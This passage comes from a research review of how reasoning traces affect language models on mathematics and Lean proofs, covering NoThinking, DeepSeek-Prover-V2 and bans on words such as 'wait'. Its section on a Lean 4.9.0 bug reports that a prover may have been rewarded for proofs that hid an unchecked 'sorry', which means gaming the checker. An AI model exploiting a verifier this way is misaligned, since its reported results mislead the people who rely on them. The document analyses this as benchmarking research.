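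They then compared two ways of remembering older attempts. In one, the prompt included the last five attempts, with their reasoning, Lean code and feedback. In the other, the model kept short notes and updated them after each attempt with new technical insights and lessons from its mistakes. With the notes, it proved 7% more theorems on average at 20% lower cost, and results varied half as much between runs. This is the closest available comparison between keeping reasoning and summarizing it in formal proving. However, Claude 4 models normally return only a summary of their thinking, so the prompt with the last five attempts probably did not contain the raw traces.

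Other provers differ in how much they carry over. *OpenProver* (2026) advises its planning model to keep its current plan, all failed attempts and ideas for later in a single "Whiteboard" file. *OProver* (2026) describes a prover whose prompt includes only the latest attempt and its errors, along with verified proofs of similar theorems. A whiteboard can prevent the model from repeating a mistake, but nobody checks the notes, so an incorrect one can stay there for the rest of the search.

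Lean can supply the missing check for facts stated formally. When *LongCat-Flash-Prover* breaks a theorem into a tree of lemmas, it shows the model each proved lemma without its proof. *HERMES* (2025) applies a similar idea to informal reasoning. It translates individual steps into Lean, stores those that pass, and retrieves the most relevant ones as assumptions for checking later steps. In the trace about *p*² − 1, such a system could store "8 divides *p*² − 1" and drop the failed plan that produced it. It would reject the claim that *p* always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. The translation into Lean still has to be accurate, and a stored fact can be true but useless.

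### Skill cards for other problems

The methods described so far reuse a trace on the problem that produced it. In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) distill traces into advice for different problems. A language model reads a problem, a trace and a verdict on the answer, then writes a short card with five fields: when the advice applies, what to do, what to avoid, what to check, and what could go wrong. The card describes the method if the answer was right, or the mistake and a remedy if it was wrong. Cards may not copy the answer or the problem's specific numbers.

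For mathematics, they built a library from 93,000 problems and tested it on 10,000 others. A keyword search finds the best-matching card for each new problem, and the model receives it with an instruction to ignore it if it is irrelevant.

| Model | Accuracy without card | With card | Output tokens without card | With card |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.8% | 95.5% | 7,490 | 6,106 |
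| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 95.1% | 94.9% | 3,453 | 1,411 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.7% | 93.7% | 1,257 | 976 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 61.4% | 819 | 650 |

Accuracy hardly changed except for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, while output fell by 18 to 59%. The savings can't all be attributed to the cards, because the default prompt for Doubao, which had the largest saving, also set a token budget, and the one for gpt-oss-120b limited each step to a draft of five words. In a separate test with a newer Doubao model on 1,000 problems, cards found by the same keyword search left the average output at 2,240 tokens and lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 95.5%. But on the hardest problems, a token budget or an instruction to be brief lowered accuracy when used without cards, while the cards largely preserved or improved it.

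Zhao and colleagues also compared cards against less processed material on 500 problems. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b was 90.6% without retrieval, 89.8% when it retrieved a raw trace, and 85.2% with a library of 2,500 cards. Only the two largest libraries did better than no retrieval, with 90.8% for 60,000 cards and 91.2% for all 93,000. Doubao did best without retrieval. A bad match can evidently do more harm than a good summary can make up for, and a large library makes good matches more likely.

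For a proof sketch, a card is at most a starting point. "Combine divisibility by coprime factors" would be good advice for the problem about 24, but it leaves out the facts about 8 and 3. Cards need less checking than the steps of a proof because the model still has to work out the details. Zhao and colleagues tested cards on final answers and programs, so it is unknown whether they would help a model write better drafts for a prover.

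### Earlier thinking in a conversation

The same choice arises when a user continues a conversation, because the software can send the earlier thinking back to the model or drop it. So far, the evidence from mathematics covers the model's earlier replies or its complete history, but not its thinking alone.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, revealed 48 word problems to three models one piece at a time. When the context kept the user's messages but left out the model's own replies, the final success rate rose from 69% to 90% for GPT-4o-mini, from 6% to 35% for Mistral-7B, and from 85% to 96% for Llama 4 Scout, though the last increase could be chance. Mistral often kept asking for information after it had everything it needed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also finds that keeping past replies lowers accuracy on problems of this kind,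 and describes a flawed argument that persisted over several turns until the model declared the problem impossible.

Keeping the history in context hurts later accuracy much more when the earlier answer is wrong. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) compares Qwen models that solved a series of mathematical problems with and without the earlier ones in context. Keeping the history lowered later accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4% when the first answer was correct, and from 80.1% to 60.4% when it was wrong.

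Experiments that delete only the earlier thinking come from tool calling, in which a model operates other software over several turns. Deleting the thinking often worsens results there. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping it improved results by about 2 to 5%. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, deleted it in eight open-weight models and found effects ranging from a gain of 4 percentage points to a loss of 51. Model size did not explain the difference. In such tasks the thinking may contain the only record of the plan, whereas a model can solve a self-contained mathematical problem again from its statement. A long proof developed over many turns is probably more like the tool-calling tasks.

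Şenol also tested replacing the history with a summary of the current state in 100-turn conversations where models had to track quantities such as budgets and stock. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. Accuracy stayed 52 to 59 percentage points higher with the summary. The summary was always correct because a separate program computed it, whereas a model's own notes could contain errors.

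## Turning the thinking off: NoThinking and DeepSeek-Prover-V2

Cao and colleagues compared drafts by different models, so they could not tell whether a reasoning model's drafts were better because of its thinking or its training. A cleaner test is to run the same model with and without thinking. In April 2025, Ma and colleagues did this with a method called NoThinking. That month, DeepSeek also released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Lean prover with one mode that reasons before writing code and another that writes the code directly.

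Whether thinking helps depends on the measure. Thinking can raise the accuracy of a single attempt and still use tokens inefficiently, and a model that does worse with one attempt may do just as well with 64.

### An empty thinking block

Ma and colleagues turn thinking off by filling in the thinking block themselves, rather than asking the model to skip it. They write one sentence in the block, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and close it. The model continues as if it had written the block and goes straight to its final response.

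Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen-32B on output from R1. They compared it with Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but was not trained this way. They tested both on seven datasets: the competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, the mathematical part of OlympiadBench, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and miniF2F and ProofNet for Lean proofs. Versions of the distilled model with 7 and 14 billion parameters behaved much like the large one on AIME.

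Under NoThinking the model still reasons, because its final response contains a worked solution. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with smaller models of the same family. With thinking turned off, the 7-billion-parameter model still wrote 1,929 tokens per response on AIME 2024, enough for a few pages of algebra. NoThinking is therefore a much milder intervention than demanding an answer with no visible working.

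The model could also have moved its thinking out of the block and into the response. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by searching for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". These words appeared in 0.9% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses without thinking and in 0.7% of its final responses after normal thinking. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 8.2% and 9.5%. Most of the remaining working was therefore ordinary step-by-step problem solving, at least on the mainly easier problems this check covered.

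The model also keeps the effects of its training when the thinking block is empty. Even without thinking, the distilled model clearly outperformed Qwen-32B-Instruct on AIME, LiveCodeBench and both Lean benchmarks. It had evidently learned something from R1's long traces that it could use without writing one itself. The experiment therefore measures what thinking adds to a model already trained on long traces, and a model without that training might do much worse.

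### One attempt or many

With no limit on length, accuracy on the Lean proofs in miniF2F and ProofNet was about the same with and without thinking for every number of attempts from 1 to 32, although NoThinking used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five datasets, the model did worse without thinking when it had a single attempt. The gap narrowed with more attempts and had closed by the largest number Ma and colleagues tried, which was 16 for OlympiadBench and LiveCodeBench and 64 for the three competitions.

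Ma and colleagues leave the result for Lean as an open question. They argue that easy theorems can't be the reason, since OpenAI's o1 reached only 30% on miniF2F in their tests and every method scored low on ProofNet. The distilled model may have been limited by its skill in Lean rather than in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, whose output it learned from, had the same weakness in the *FATE* experiments. If a model can't turn a good argument into valid code, thinking more about the argument will hardly raise its score.

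On the competition problems, luck may explain part of the catching up. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and pass@64 gives full credit if any of 64 attempts hits it, however bad the argument. Ma and colleagues looked instead at how much a model's answers to the same question vary, which they measured by the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of attempts that gave the *i*-th distinct answer. If all attempts give the same answer, the entropy is zero and further attempts add nothing.

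Average entropy was higher with thinking in some tests and lower in others. But entropy varied less from question to question without thinking, which may mean that the model got stuck on one wrong answer less often. Ma and colleagues call this pattern consistent. In their figures, the variation is smaller without thinking in five of the six comparisons, though by only 0.01 in one of them, and identical in the sixth. They also say that diversity does not fully explain the results.

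Much of NoThinking's advantage in pass@k disappears when the attempts are reduced to a single answer. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with up to 3,500 tokens per attempt, the chance of at least one correct attempt was 53.7% without thinking and 40.0% with it. When Ma and colleagues took the most frequent answer as the final answer, the scores were 33.3% and 30.0%, or ten and nine problems correct.

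A vote that gives more weight to responses in which the model was more confident of each token changed nothing on AIME 2025. On AMC 2023, where a simple majority vote had left the two modes tied at 77.5%, the weighted vote raised NoThinking to 85.0%, while normal thinking stayed at 77.5%.

For Lean proofs, the proof assistant checks the attempts, so no vote is needed to choose one. On miniF2F and ProofNet, several short parallel attempts without thinking matched the accuracy of one response with full thinking, with a quarter of the tokens and a seventh of the latency. Ma and colleagues define latency as the length of the longest parallel attempt. On OlympiadBench, a vote over parallel attempts without thinking reached 55.8%, against 54.1% for one response with full thinking, at a ninth of the latency. That comparison somewhat overstates NoThinking's advantage, because latency leaves out the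 tokens in all the other attempts.

### The same number of tokens

Ma and colleagues set a token budget to compare the two modes at equal length. A model that reached the limit had to give its final answer immediately. If it was still thinking, the software first closed the thinking block. On AMC 2023 with a budget of 700 tokens, NoThinking scored 51.3% and normal thinking scored 28.9%.

Thinking was unlikely to do well under a 700-token limit. On MATH500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems, Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3,674 tokens with thinking and 697 without. If AMC problems take about as many tokens, the limit leaves room for many complete solutions but cuts off most thinking long before it ends. When tokens are this limited, a short finished solution is therefore better than an interrupted search, but the result is weak evidence about how well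 thinking works when it runs to its end.

Below about 3,000 tokens, NoThinking was ahead for any number of attempts. At around 3,500, normal thinking did better with one attempt, but NoThinking did better with two or more. On LiveCodeBench, however, thinking was ahead on a single attempt even at small budgets. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the length of the responses, since emptying the thinking block saved few tokens on programming problems.

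### Easy problems and hard ones

Zhang and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens per response, enough for most of the thinking to finish. They also dropped the dummy sentence and left the thinking block empty. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt, with the average number of tokens in brackets. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
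| 7B with thinking | 87.9% (682) | 90.2% (3,674) | 53.5% (10,306) |
| 7B without thinking | 85.1% (283) | 80.6% (697) | 24.2% (1,929) |
| 1.5B with thinking | 79.0% (978) | 80.6% (4,887) | 29.4% (12,073) |
| 1.5B without thinking | 69.8% (280) | 67.2% (658) | 14.0% (2,190) |

Without thinking, the larger model lost about three points on grade-school problems, ten on MATH500 and 29 on AIME, where the loss was more than half its score. On levels 1 to 3 of MATH500's five difficulty levels, it did about as well without thinking as with it, and slightly better on level 1.

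Which problems are easy depends on the model. The smaller one lost nine points even on grade-school problems. Zhang and colleagues tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters. A much stronger model would presumably need its thinking only for problems well beyond AIME, so these thresholds don't carry over to the leading models of 2026.

On AIME, one response with thinking uses about as many tokens as five responses without it. If the larger model had a 24.2% chance of solving every problem without thinking, the probability that at least one of five independent attempts is correct would be 1 − 0.758⁵, or 75%. The real figure must be lower, because some problems are nearly hopeless without thinking and others nearly certain, and repeated attempts barely help with either kind. Five attempts could still well include a correct answer more often than the 53.5% of the time that one response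 with thinking is correct, but without an answer key, the user would have to work out which answer was correct.

Zhang and colleagues then trained both models to decide for themselves when to think. Each response received the score

*A* = *δ* · *s* + *R* − *R*₀.

Here *s* is 1 if the response skips the thinking and 0 if it doesn't, *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *R*₀ is the original model's success rate on that problem. The bonus *δ* was 0.05. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time with thinking, skipping the thinking earns a higher average reward if the model solves the problem more than 85% of the time without it. Because the original model almost never skipped its thinking, the software forced half of the training responses to begin by closing the thinking block.

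After training, the 7-billion-parameter model skipped thinking on 99.6% of GSM8K problems, 76.6% of MATH500 and 6.3% of AIME. Its accuracy rose slightly on all three sets, and its responses were 40% shorter on average. Even with no bonus, the smaller model learned to skip thinking on 70% of GSM8K and half of MATH500, but almost none of AIME.

The most informative result is on the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, where the trained model scored 91.0% almost entirely without thinking, compared with 85.1% for the original model with an empty thinking block. Some of the loss in experiments like NoThinking may therefore come from using a model in a mode it wasn't trained for, and training may repair that loss. But the training also included 40,000 math problems, which could have improved the model in either mode.

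### A prover with two modes

DeepSeek's provers could already turn reasoning on or off before NoThinking. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe a model that writes either plain Lean or Lean with natural-language reasoning in the comments, depending on the prompt. They hoped that the reasoning would lead the model to plan its proofs instead of trying powerful tactics on every goal. With 128 attempts per problem, the reasoning raised the score from 50.5% to 51.6% on miniF2F (about three problems) and from 17.5% to 18.2% on ProofNet (about one problem).

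That reasoning had to be short, since a proof and its comments could use at most 2,048 tokens in total. The prover had also learned to reason this way from comments that another model added to finished proofs. Such comments describe a proof without showing how anyone might have found it.

In DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the reasoning comes before the code and is far longer. On miniF2F, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 4,489 tokens with reasoning and 443 without, and the 671-billion-parameter model wrote 6,752 with and 762 without. The large model learned to reason from the output of a pipeline much like DSP+. DeepSeek-V3 analyzed a theorem in natural language and wrote a Lean sketch, and a small prover tried to fill the gaps. The DeepSeek team selected theorems that the small prover could prove piece by piece but not in one go. They joined each finished proof to V3's reasoning, producing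 a few hundred examples for the model to imitate.

The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding every proof that Lean accepted. At first the proofs often departed from the plan in the model's reasoning, so the team added a penalty for omitting any planned lemma, and accuracy improved, especially on complex theorems. In reasoning mode, the model thus produces something close to a draft and a sketch, which it then completes.

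The next table compares the two modes at the largest number of attempts for each benchmark. CombiBench is a set of combinatorics competition problems, 77 of which ran in DeepSeek's version of Lean.

| Benchmark and attempts | 7B without reasoning | 7B with | 671B without reasoning | 671B with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| miniF2F, 8,192 | 75.0% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| ProofNet, 1,024 | 24.7% | 29.6% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
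| ProverBench, 512 | 49.5% | 51.7% | 52.3% | 59.1% |
| CombiBench, 16 | 8 problems | 10 problems | 9 problems | 12 problems |
| PutnamBench, 1,024 | 23 problems | 11 problems | 16 problems | 49 problems |

The large model did better with reasoning on all five benchmarks, and the small model did better on four. ProverBench includes 15 recent AIME problems whose Lean statements contain the correct answer. The large model proved two of them without reasoning and six with it, while the small model proved one either way.

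On miniF2F, the gain also depends on the number of attempts.

| Attempts | 7B without reasoning | 7B with | 671B without reasoning | 671B with |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 55.5% | 58.6% | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 68.0% | 75.6% | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 73.2% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 75.0% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 88.9% |

On a single attempt, reasoning raised the score by two or three points, not much more than the random variation between runs. With 32 attempts, it raised the score by about eight. Ma and colleagues found the reverse on competition answers, where extra attempts closed the gap. A model can't guess a Lean proof by luck as it can a three-digit number, so extra attempts help only if it has a real chance of finding a proof. Reasoning apparently gives it that chance on theorems it would otherwise almost never prove.

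Whether to use reasoning also depends on the token budget. The large model uses as many tokens on one attempt with reasoning as on nine without. If the budget is no larger than that, nine attempts without reasoning are probably the better choice, since a single one already succeeds nearly as often as an attempt with reasoning, and 32 of them reach a success rate of 73.8%.

With a larger token budget, the models prove more problems with reasoning than without it. The large model proved 82.4% of miniF2F with up to 32 reasoning attempts per problem, which take roughly 216,000 tokens if all are used. Without reasoning, it proved only 78.3% with up to 8,192 attempts, which take about 6.2 million tokens if all are used. The small model proved 75.6% with 32 reasoning attempts and 75.0% with 8,192 attempts without reasoning.

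Reasoning helped this prover but did nothing for the distilled model on the same two Lean benchmarks. The most likely reason is the difference in their training. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had been trained to turn its plans into matching Lean lemmas, whereas the distilled model had learned from R1, which writes Lean badly. The prover's reasoning mode also received an extra stage of reinforcement learning, so part of its lead over the non-reasoning mode may come from that stage and not from the reasoning itself.

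The DeepSeek team noticed that even in the mode without reasoning, the large model often put short natural-language comments in its code, although nothing in the prompt asked for them. They suggest these comments work as implicit reasoning.

### The Putnam result and a bug in Lean

PutnamBench is the one benchmark on which reasoning seemed to hurt performance. The small model solved 11 problems in 32 attempts, 15 in 128 and 23 in 1,024 without reasoning, compared with 9, 10 and 11 with reasoning. The large model also solved fewer problems than the small one when neither reasoned, 16 against 23.

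The DeepSeek team explain this as a skill that the small model learned through reinforcement learning and that suited a particular group of problems. Without reasoning, the small model solved 13 problems that the large model never solved. Its proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, two Mathlib items that deal with the sizes of finite sets and do not appear in the large model's proofs.

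Members of the Lean community soon found another explanation for at least some of these proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), a post on the community's discussion forum, describes a bug in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal and can leave a `sorry` behind. If the proof also jumped from one level of Lean's type system to another, this version of Lean did not report the `sorry` or pass the theorem to the kernel, the core program that checks proofs. To a user, the result looked like a successful proof.

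`Cardinal.toNat` is one way to make such a jump, so Rute found it especially suspicious that the DeepSeek team named this technique as characteristic of the small model. Training rewarded the model whenever Lean seemed to accept a proof, so the model could learn to get around the check as well as to do real mathematics. According to Rute, a standard command that lists the axioms behind a theorem would have exposed the problem by reporting that the theorem did not exist.

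*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) attributes at least three of DeepSeek's published proofs to the bug, which later versions of Lean have fixed. Two are PutnamBench solutions by the small model and one is from miniF2F. Removing those two would still leave the small model with 21 problems solved without reasoning, against 11 with it. But more of its proofs may rely on the bug. If none of the 13 problems that only the small model solved had a valid proof, 10 would remain, about the same as with reasoning. The drop from 23 to 11 is therefore poor evidence that reasoning harms a small prover.

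The large model's gain on PutnamBench seems more reliable. A later leaderboard in *Pythagoras-Prover* lists it as solving 47 problems in 1,024 attempts, two fewer than DeepSeek reported but about three times the 16 it solved without reasoning. On miniF2F, Rute expected the score to change by one problem, far less than the gap between the scores with and without reasoning.

ProverBench has faults of another kind. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an error in a problem about the integer solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. The problem's source gives the general solution as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, with *u* = *y* − 2*x*, which swaps *x* and *u*. The Lean version also omits the definition of *u*. With *x* = 0, *y* = 1, *u* = 0 and *n* = 0, the equation holds but the conclusion becomes 0 = 1, so no prover can prove the theorem in either mode. Such errors lower both modes' scores, so they are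 unlikely to have produced the large model's gain of almost seven points there.

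## Suppressing or adding words such as “wait”

Some researchers keep the thinking block but ban a few words in it, mostly reflection words such as "wait". This is a narrower experiment than emptying the block, which removes the model's plans, calculations and checks together. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software lowers the scores of the banned tokens so far that the model has to pick another. Other researchers instead add "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop thinking.

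Three groups published results on such bans in June 2025, and their conclusions seem incompatible. Qian and colleagues found that a ban lowers accuracy, while Ding and colleagues found almost no effect. In the third group's tests, a method called NoWait shortened reasoning and left accuracy about the same or better.

### Peaks of information about the answer

To measure how much a model's internal state reveals about the correct answer, Qian and colleagues estimated the mutual information between them. For two quantities *X* and *Y*, this is

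*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

summed over all pairs of values. It is zero if knowing *X* tells you nothing about *Y*. Suppose the answer to a question is yes or no with equal probability, and *X* is a hint. With logarithms to base 2, a hint that is always right carries 1 bit of information, a hint that is right 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits, and a coin toss carries none.

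A model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, so its probabilities are very hard to estimate. Qian and colleagues therefore used a substitute, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures dependence but not in bits. Each sample pairs a state with a correct answer, which the model has also converted into a list of numbers. For every two samples, the criterion calculates how similar the states are and how similar the answers are. The result is high if similar states tend to go with similar answers.

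The measure was low and steady in most places, with sudden peaks at 0.5% to 5% of the tokens, depending on the model. The tokens that the peak states made most likely were often "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", but plainer words were also common. For QwQ-32B, the most frequent were "To", "the", "we" and "Let". The analyzed responses averaged 490 to 512 tokens, so the analysis probably covers only the opening of most traces.

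They also prove that more information about the answer tightens the bounds on a model's error rate. The proof sums the information each token adds to the earlier ones, whereas a peak is measured from one token alone, so it could repeat what an earlier state already contained.

The ban is more direct evidence. Banning the words found at the peaks substantially lowered accuracy on three mathematical benchmarks, while banning the same number of other tokens hardly changed it. But the words at the peaks include "So" and "Therefore", which a model needs for ordinary deduction. Other tokens picked at random may be ones the model rarely uses, in which case banning them would have little effect anyway.

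Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), a different group from the one behind *FormalMATH*, ran a better control in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They compared banning 31 reflection words, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", with banning ordinary words of similar frequency, such as "number" and "given". On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 21.6% with no ban, 23.4% without the reflection words and 20.5% without the ordinary ones. On GSM8K it scored 91.2%, 89.5% and 88.4% respectively. Banning common words of any kind can evidently lower scores, and the reflection words mattered no more than the ordinary ones.

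### More reflection words in wrong answers

Ding and colleagues counted reflection words in 6,023 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and found twice as many in wrong responses as in right ones. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports the same pattern on AIME for this model and the 7-billion-parameter version.

Question difficulty alone could produce this result. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, gets 90 right, and uses 40 reflection words per response. It also answers 100 hard questions, gets 20 right, and uses 120 reflection words per response. The right responses then average 55 reflection words and the wrong ones 111, even though the number of reflection words doesn't affect success on either kind of question. Comparing several responses to the same question, as Feng and colleagues did when they studied failed steps, would remove this effect.

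Errors can also cause a model to use reflection words. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo-3 the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one inserted arithmetic error. They then checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, "wait" appeared in 74% of the cases with an error and 25% of those without. A response that has gone wrong will therefore contain more of these words, even if they always help.

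Ding and colleagues have some evidence that the words themselves cause problems. Inserting "wait" once into each of 100 responses that lacked it made the model about 100 times as likely to write it again over the next 20 tokens. This could start a loop of repeated checks that uses up the token limit.

They then banned eight words, including "wait", "but" and "maybe", with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. Average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks went from 43.9% to 44.0%, and responses became 31% shorter. Accuracy rose 1.8 points on AMC and fell about 1.6 points on each of the two AIME sets. An empty thinking block saved slightly fewer tokens and lowered average accuracy to 41.8%.

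### NoWait and larger models

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* describes NoWait, which bans 17 words, including "check", "verify", "another" and "now" as well as the usual reflection words. The researchers tested it on three models trained with reinforcement learning, two with 32 billion parameters and Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The limit was 32,768 tokens. The table shows accuracy before and after the ban, with the change in length in brackets.

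| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−28%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

Each AIME set has 30 problems, and the developers generally ran each test five times, so a change of two points is about three responses out of 150. The reduction in length is much clearer than any change in accuracy. NoWait also preserves accuracy far better than removing the thinking block does. With NoThinking and a budget of 10,000 tokens, QwQ-32B scored only 46.7% on AIME 2024.

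Shorter thinking would save tokens in a pipeline like DSP+, which discards the thinking anyway. But these experiments measure only final answers, so banning words such as “wait” might still make the drafts worse.

A later experiment on models of this size found a loss. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared how likely models were to open a paragraph with particular words in right and wrong responses. For the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the average probability of "Wait" was 15% in right responses and 26% in wrong ones. These are averages per paragraph, so the greater length of wrong responses does not explain the gap, although problem difficulty still could.

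They then banned the five words most strongly associated with wrong answers. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH500 and a set of science questions fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for the distilled model and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. Banning the five words associated with right answers, such as "Therefore", lowered accuracy less. Words associated with wrong answers can therefore still be useful.

The banned words differed between the two models. The distilled model could not use "Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If", while QwQ could not use "Alternatively", "The", "In", "If" and "This". Because QwQ could still write "Wait", its lower score is not evidence about the effect of banning that word, and banning "The" might well disrupt any text.

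### Why the bans gave different results

The next table sets the experiments side by side. It includes a test of NoWait on a smaller model from *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*.

| Source | Model | Words banned | Benchmark | No ban | Ban |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Ding and colleagues | Distilled, 1.5B | 8 | Six mathematical sets | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | Distilled, 1.5B | 31 | AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
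| Yu and colleagues | Distilled, 7B | 31 | AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* | Distilled, 7B | 17 | AMC 2023 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| NoWait | QwQ-32B | 17 | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Distilled, 32B | 5 | AIME 2024, MATH500, science | 81.0% | 77.3% |

Token limits account for part of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues and *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* allowed only 4,096 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.6% on AIME 2024 under that limit, but 53.5% under Zhang and colleagues' limit of 16,000. The model must often have run out of tokens under the tighter limit. If a ban shortens the reasoning, more responses finish, which can hide any harm the ban does. This problem also applies to Ding and colleagues, whose model averaged about 7,400 tokens on AIME 2024 with a limit of 8,192. It applies much less to NoWait, whose limit was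 about twice the average length.

The effect also depends on how the model was trained. With NoWait, distilled Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored about the same as before. The NoWait paper attributes the difference to distillation, but the distilled models were also smaller. Hwang and colleagues' distilled model supports the paper's explanation, because it lost 3.7 points despite having 32 billion parameters.

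Most of these results fit the explanation that distilled models rely on reflection words for hard problems, but a tight token limit hides this because banning the words also saves tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in Yu and colleagues' test is an exception, since it lost five points despite the tight limit. However, five points is only one or two AIME problems, and the banned list included "I", "we" and "Let", which are hard to avoid in a proof. Testing the explanation properly would require varying the limit while keeping the model and the word list the same.

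The effect also depends on the number of attempts, as it did with NoThinking. Yu and colleagues' ban raised the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 48.1% to 58.8%, a much larger gain than on a single attempt.

### Checking without the words

A model can still check its work when it is banned from writing "wait". Qian and colleagues saw models write "But wait" when they could not write "Wait". They suggest this is one reason accuracy sometimes recovered as they banned more words. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model that could not use its reflection words wrote, "There must be a mistake in my understanding," reread a word problem about apples, and corrected its answer from 170 to 350.

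To measure this more broadly, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini classify responses by whether they contained any checking. On GSM8K, almost all of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses that had included checking still did under the ban. When the prompt asked the model to avoid the words and use formal, objective language, many responses no longer included any checking. The request therefore changed the model's behavior more than the strict ban did.

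The ban may mainly remove repetition. NoWait compares two solutions by Qwen3-32B to the same AMC problem. Without the ban, the model derived essentially the same algebra five times, with remarks such as "let me check again". With the ban, it discarded a false root as soon as it appeared and substituted its solution into both original equations, which is all the checking the problem needs.

*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more selective ban that blocks "wait" only where the model gives it a low probability, because checks that merely confirm a correct step tend to start with a low-probability "wait". Responses became shorter without losing accuracy, and the model still introduced necessary checks with other words.

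*ReflCtrl* (2025) targets the checking itself by shifting a model's internal state away from a direction associated with reflection. On GSM8K, this cut the text in reflection steps by 75 to 85% and other text by 34 to 44%. However, the paper identified reflection steps by keywords, so a check without a keyword would have counted as ordinary reasoning.

Training experiments give the clearest evidence that a model can improve at mathematics without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 cases in which reinforcement learning started from a model that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 cases. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. The prompt format partly explains its low starting score, but the final score is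 still high. No other reflection word on their list took the place of "wait".

Models usually pick up the word from training data. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait", then trained it with reinforcement learning. The word disappeared, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. But a model that has learned to start its checks with "wait" may still depend on the word, which would explain why banning it harms distilled models most.

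The opening word of a step can also influence what follows. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* reports an experiment in which a larger model chose only the first token of each step and a smaller model wrote the rest. The larger model's tokens made up 2.9% of the output but raised average accuracy by 6.2%. The benefit came from choosing a suitable word for each step, which a blanket ban on certain words cannot do.

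### Forcing the model to continue

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three distilled models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Whenever a model generated the marker that closes its thinking block, they replaced the marker with "Wait" and let the model continue. They repeated this many times.

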